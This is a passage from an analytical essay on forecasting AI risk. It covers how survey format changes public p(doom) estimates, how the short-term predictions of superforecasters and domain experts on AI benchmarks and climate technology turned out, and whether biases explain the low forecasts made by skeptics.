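Members of the public who are asked for a p(doom) may not have one. The tournament's organizers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%, or 1 in 50. In a follow-up, the organizers showed people from the same sample ten reference points, including a coin toss at 1 in 2, death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and a newborn's chance of becoming US president at 1 in 10 million, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. For extinction from any cause, the estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

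The new format and the list of examples were introduced together, so either could explain the result. The format could matter because people usually see percentages in contexts like elections, where most figures lie between 5 and 95, and associate odds of one in a million with lotteries. But the examples also showed people how small a number they could give. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed separating the two effects by writing the same examples as percentages, so that death by lightning would become 0.0003%.

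The former believer in AI risk who blamed percentages for inflating estimates was right that the format can matter enormously. But the smaller number isn't necessarily correct, because a list that ends with a newborn becoming president may lower answers as much as a percentage scale raises them. The result undermines any claim that the public overrates or underrates the risk, since the public's estimate depended on the format.

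Experts are probably less swayed by how the question is asked. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts because most had already thought about the question, and on superforecasters because they are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be huge, and asked whether experts who say 2% might have said 1 in 50,000 if asked in odds. Repeating the experiment with experts would test this.

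Who is surveyed can also affect the results. Before an event at Harvard University, audience members chose from ranges of probability for extinction or permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 40–60%. AI researchers in a 2023 survey typed in their own figures, and their median was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) mentions the ranges as one possible reason for the difference. It adds that the audience chose to come, the wording had changed, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, so nobody can tell how much of the gap was due to the ranges.

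### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including several about AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
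| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were surprised, and superforecasters more so. One can measure the difference by asking how many times more probability the experts gave to each result, and multiplying:

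2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The same improvements in language models contributed to all four results. This likelihood ratio would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the results were independent, but if they should be counted as one surprise, the ratio is somewhere between 2 and 4.

Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate on the questions. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

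Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A formula that continues the current trend beat them as well.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk. Participants who worried about extinction were about as accurate as those who didn't.

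### Eighteen months of underestimates

More recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares forecasts by several groups with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

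| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
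| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus, a skeptic, called his forecast "pure fantasy". It soon came true, though one case can't show how often Marcus's dismissals are wrong.

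Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Some writers concerned about AI risk expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to roughly 75%. At 75%, what the scenario expects to take a year takes 16 months. They overestimated progress, while the superforecasters underestimated it, and their errors were smaller than most people's.

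### Were the low forecasts biased?

Normalcy bias, the absurdity heuristic and exponential growth bias would all make people expect too little from AI. The record therefore fits what concerned writers say about skeptics, but it also fits other explanations. The climate forecasts count against a general normalcy bias. Superforecasters predicted 32 times more carbon capture than there was, which they would not have done if they had assumed that the world always stays much the same. These forecasts don't rule out a bias that affects only judgments of AI, but a critic would need a reason to think that AI triggers it and carbon capture doesn't.

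Caution is another possibility. A person who has watched many technologies disappoint should discount promises about the next one, and the success of the no-change formula shows that such discounting is often right. That person would have been badly wrong about AI without making a mistake in reasoning.

Todd describes one error of each kind in his own forecasts. In early 2025, AI had recently begun to improve faster and nobody knew whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable given the evidence he had. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This second error is closer to exponential growth bias, because he was adding where he should have multiplied. He says he corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved,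 which makes it hard to tell how much each had contributed.

Todd's case also makes it harder to use the forecasting record against skeptics. He had argued publicly that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and he still underestimated AI's progress, so whatever led people to expect too little also affected some people who take the subject seriously.

None of these forecasts concern a catastrophe, either. A superforecaster who was wrong about a mathematics contest may be wrong about extinction too, but the tournament's conditional estimates suggest that correcting superforecasters' timelines would have a limited effect on their extinction forecasts. Superforecasters who answered the later survey gave a 0.225% chance of extinction by AI, and 1% if AI could replace human labour by 2070. Becoming certain about 2070 would raise their estimate about fourfold, which is still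 far below the experts' 6%. An arrival in 2030 might raise it more, since AI would then have longer to do harm before 2100. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

Waiting won't help much either. The superforecasters gave extinction by AI before 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, and the experts 0.02%. If humanity survives until then, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be

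0.999999 ÷ 0.9998 ≈ 1.0002

so a reader should hardly change their mind about which group to trust.

### Measuring bias in the camps themselves

Neither the tournament nor the adversarial collaboration measured individual participants' biases, but the Forecasting Research Institute noticed signs of personality differences. Skeptics in the collaboration spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered emails more readily, which suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. The institute presents these as ideas for future research. Neither trait is an error, since a conscientious person may check the evidence more thoroughly and an open-minded one may see a real danger sooner.

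To find out whether biases divide the camps, researchers would have to recruit people from both who know similar amounts about AI. Before anyone mentioned AI, participants would answer questions that have right answers, such as the Linda problem and questions about exponential growth. They would also say how much they would pay to prevent harms of different sizes. The researchers would publish their predictions in advance, for example that people who underestimate exponential growth give a lower p(doom). They would need about 64 people in each camp to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the usual statistical test. The collaboration had 11 in each.

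A difference in scores would show that one camp was more prone to an error, but not that the error had affected its view of AI. So the researchers would then teach half the participants, chosen at random, to avoid the error, as Lammers and colleagues did with the doubling of virus cases. They should ask for p(doom) both as a percentage and as odds, to check that any change didn't depend on the format. If skeptics learned to calculate exponential growth correctly and still gave extinction a 0.1% chance, exponential growth bias would be an unlikely explanation for their low estimates.
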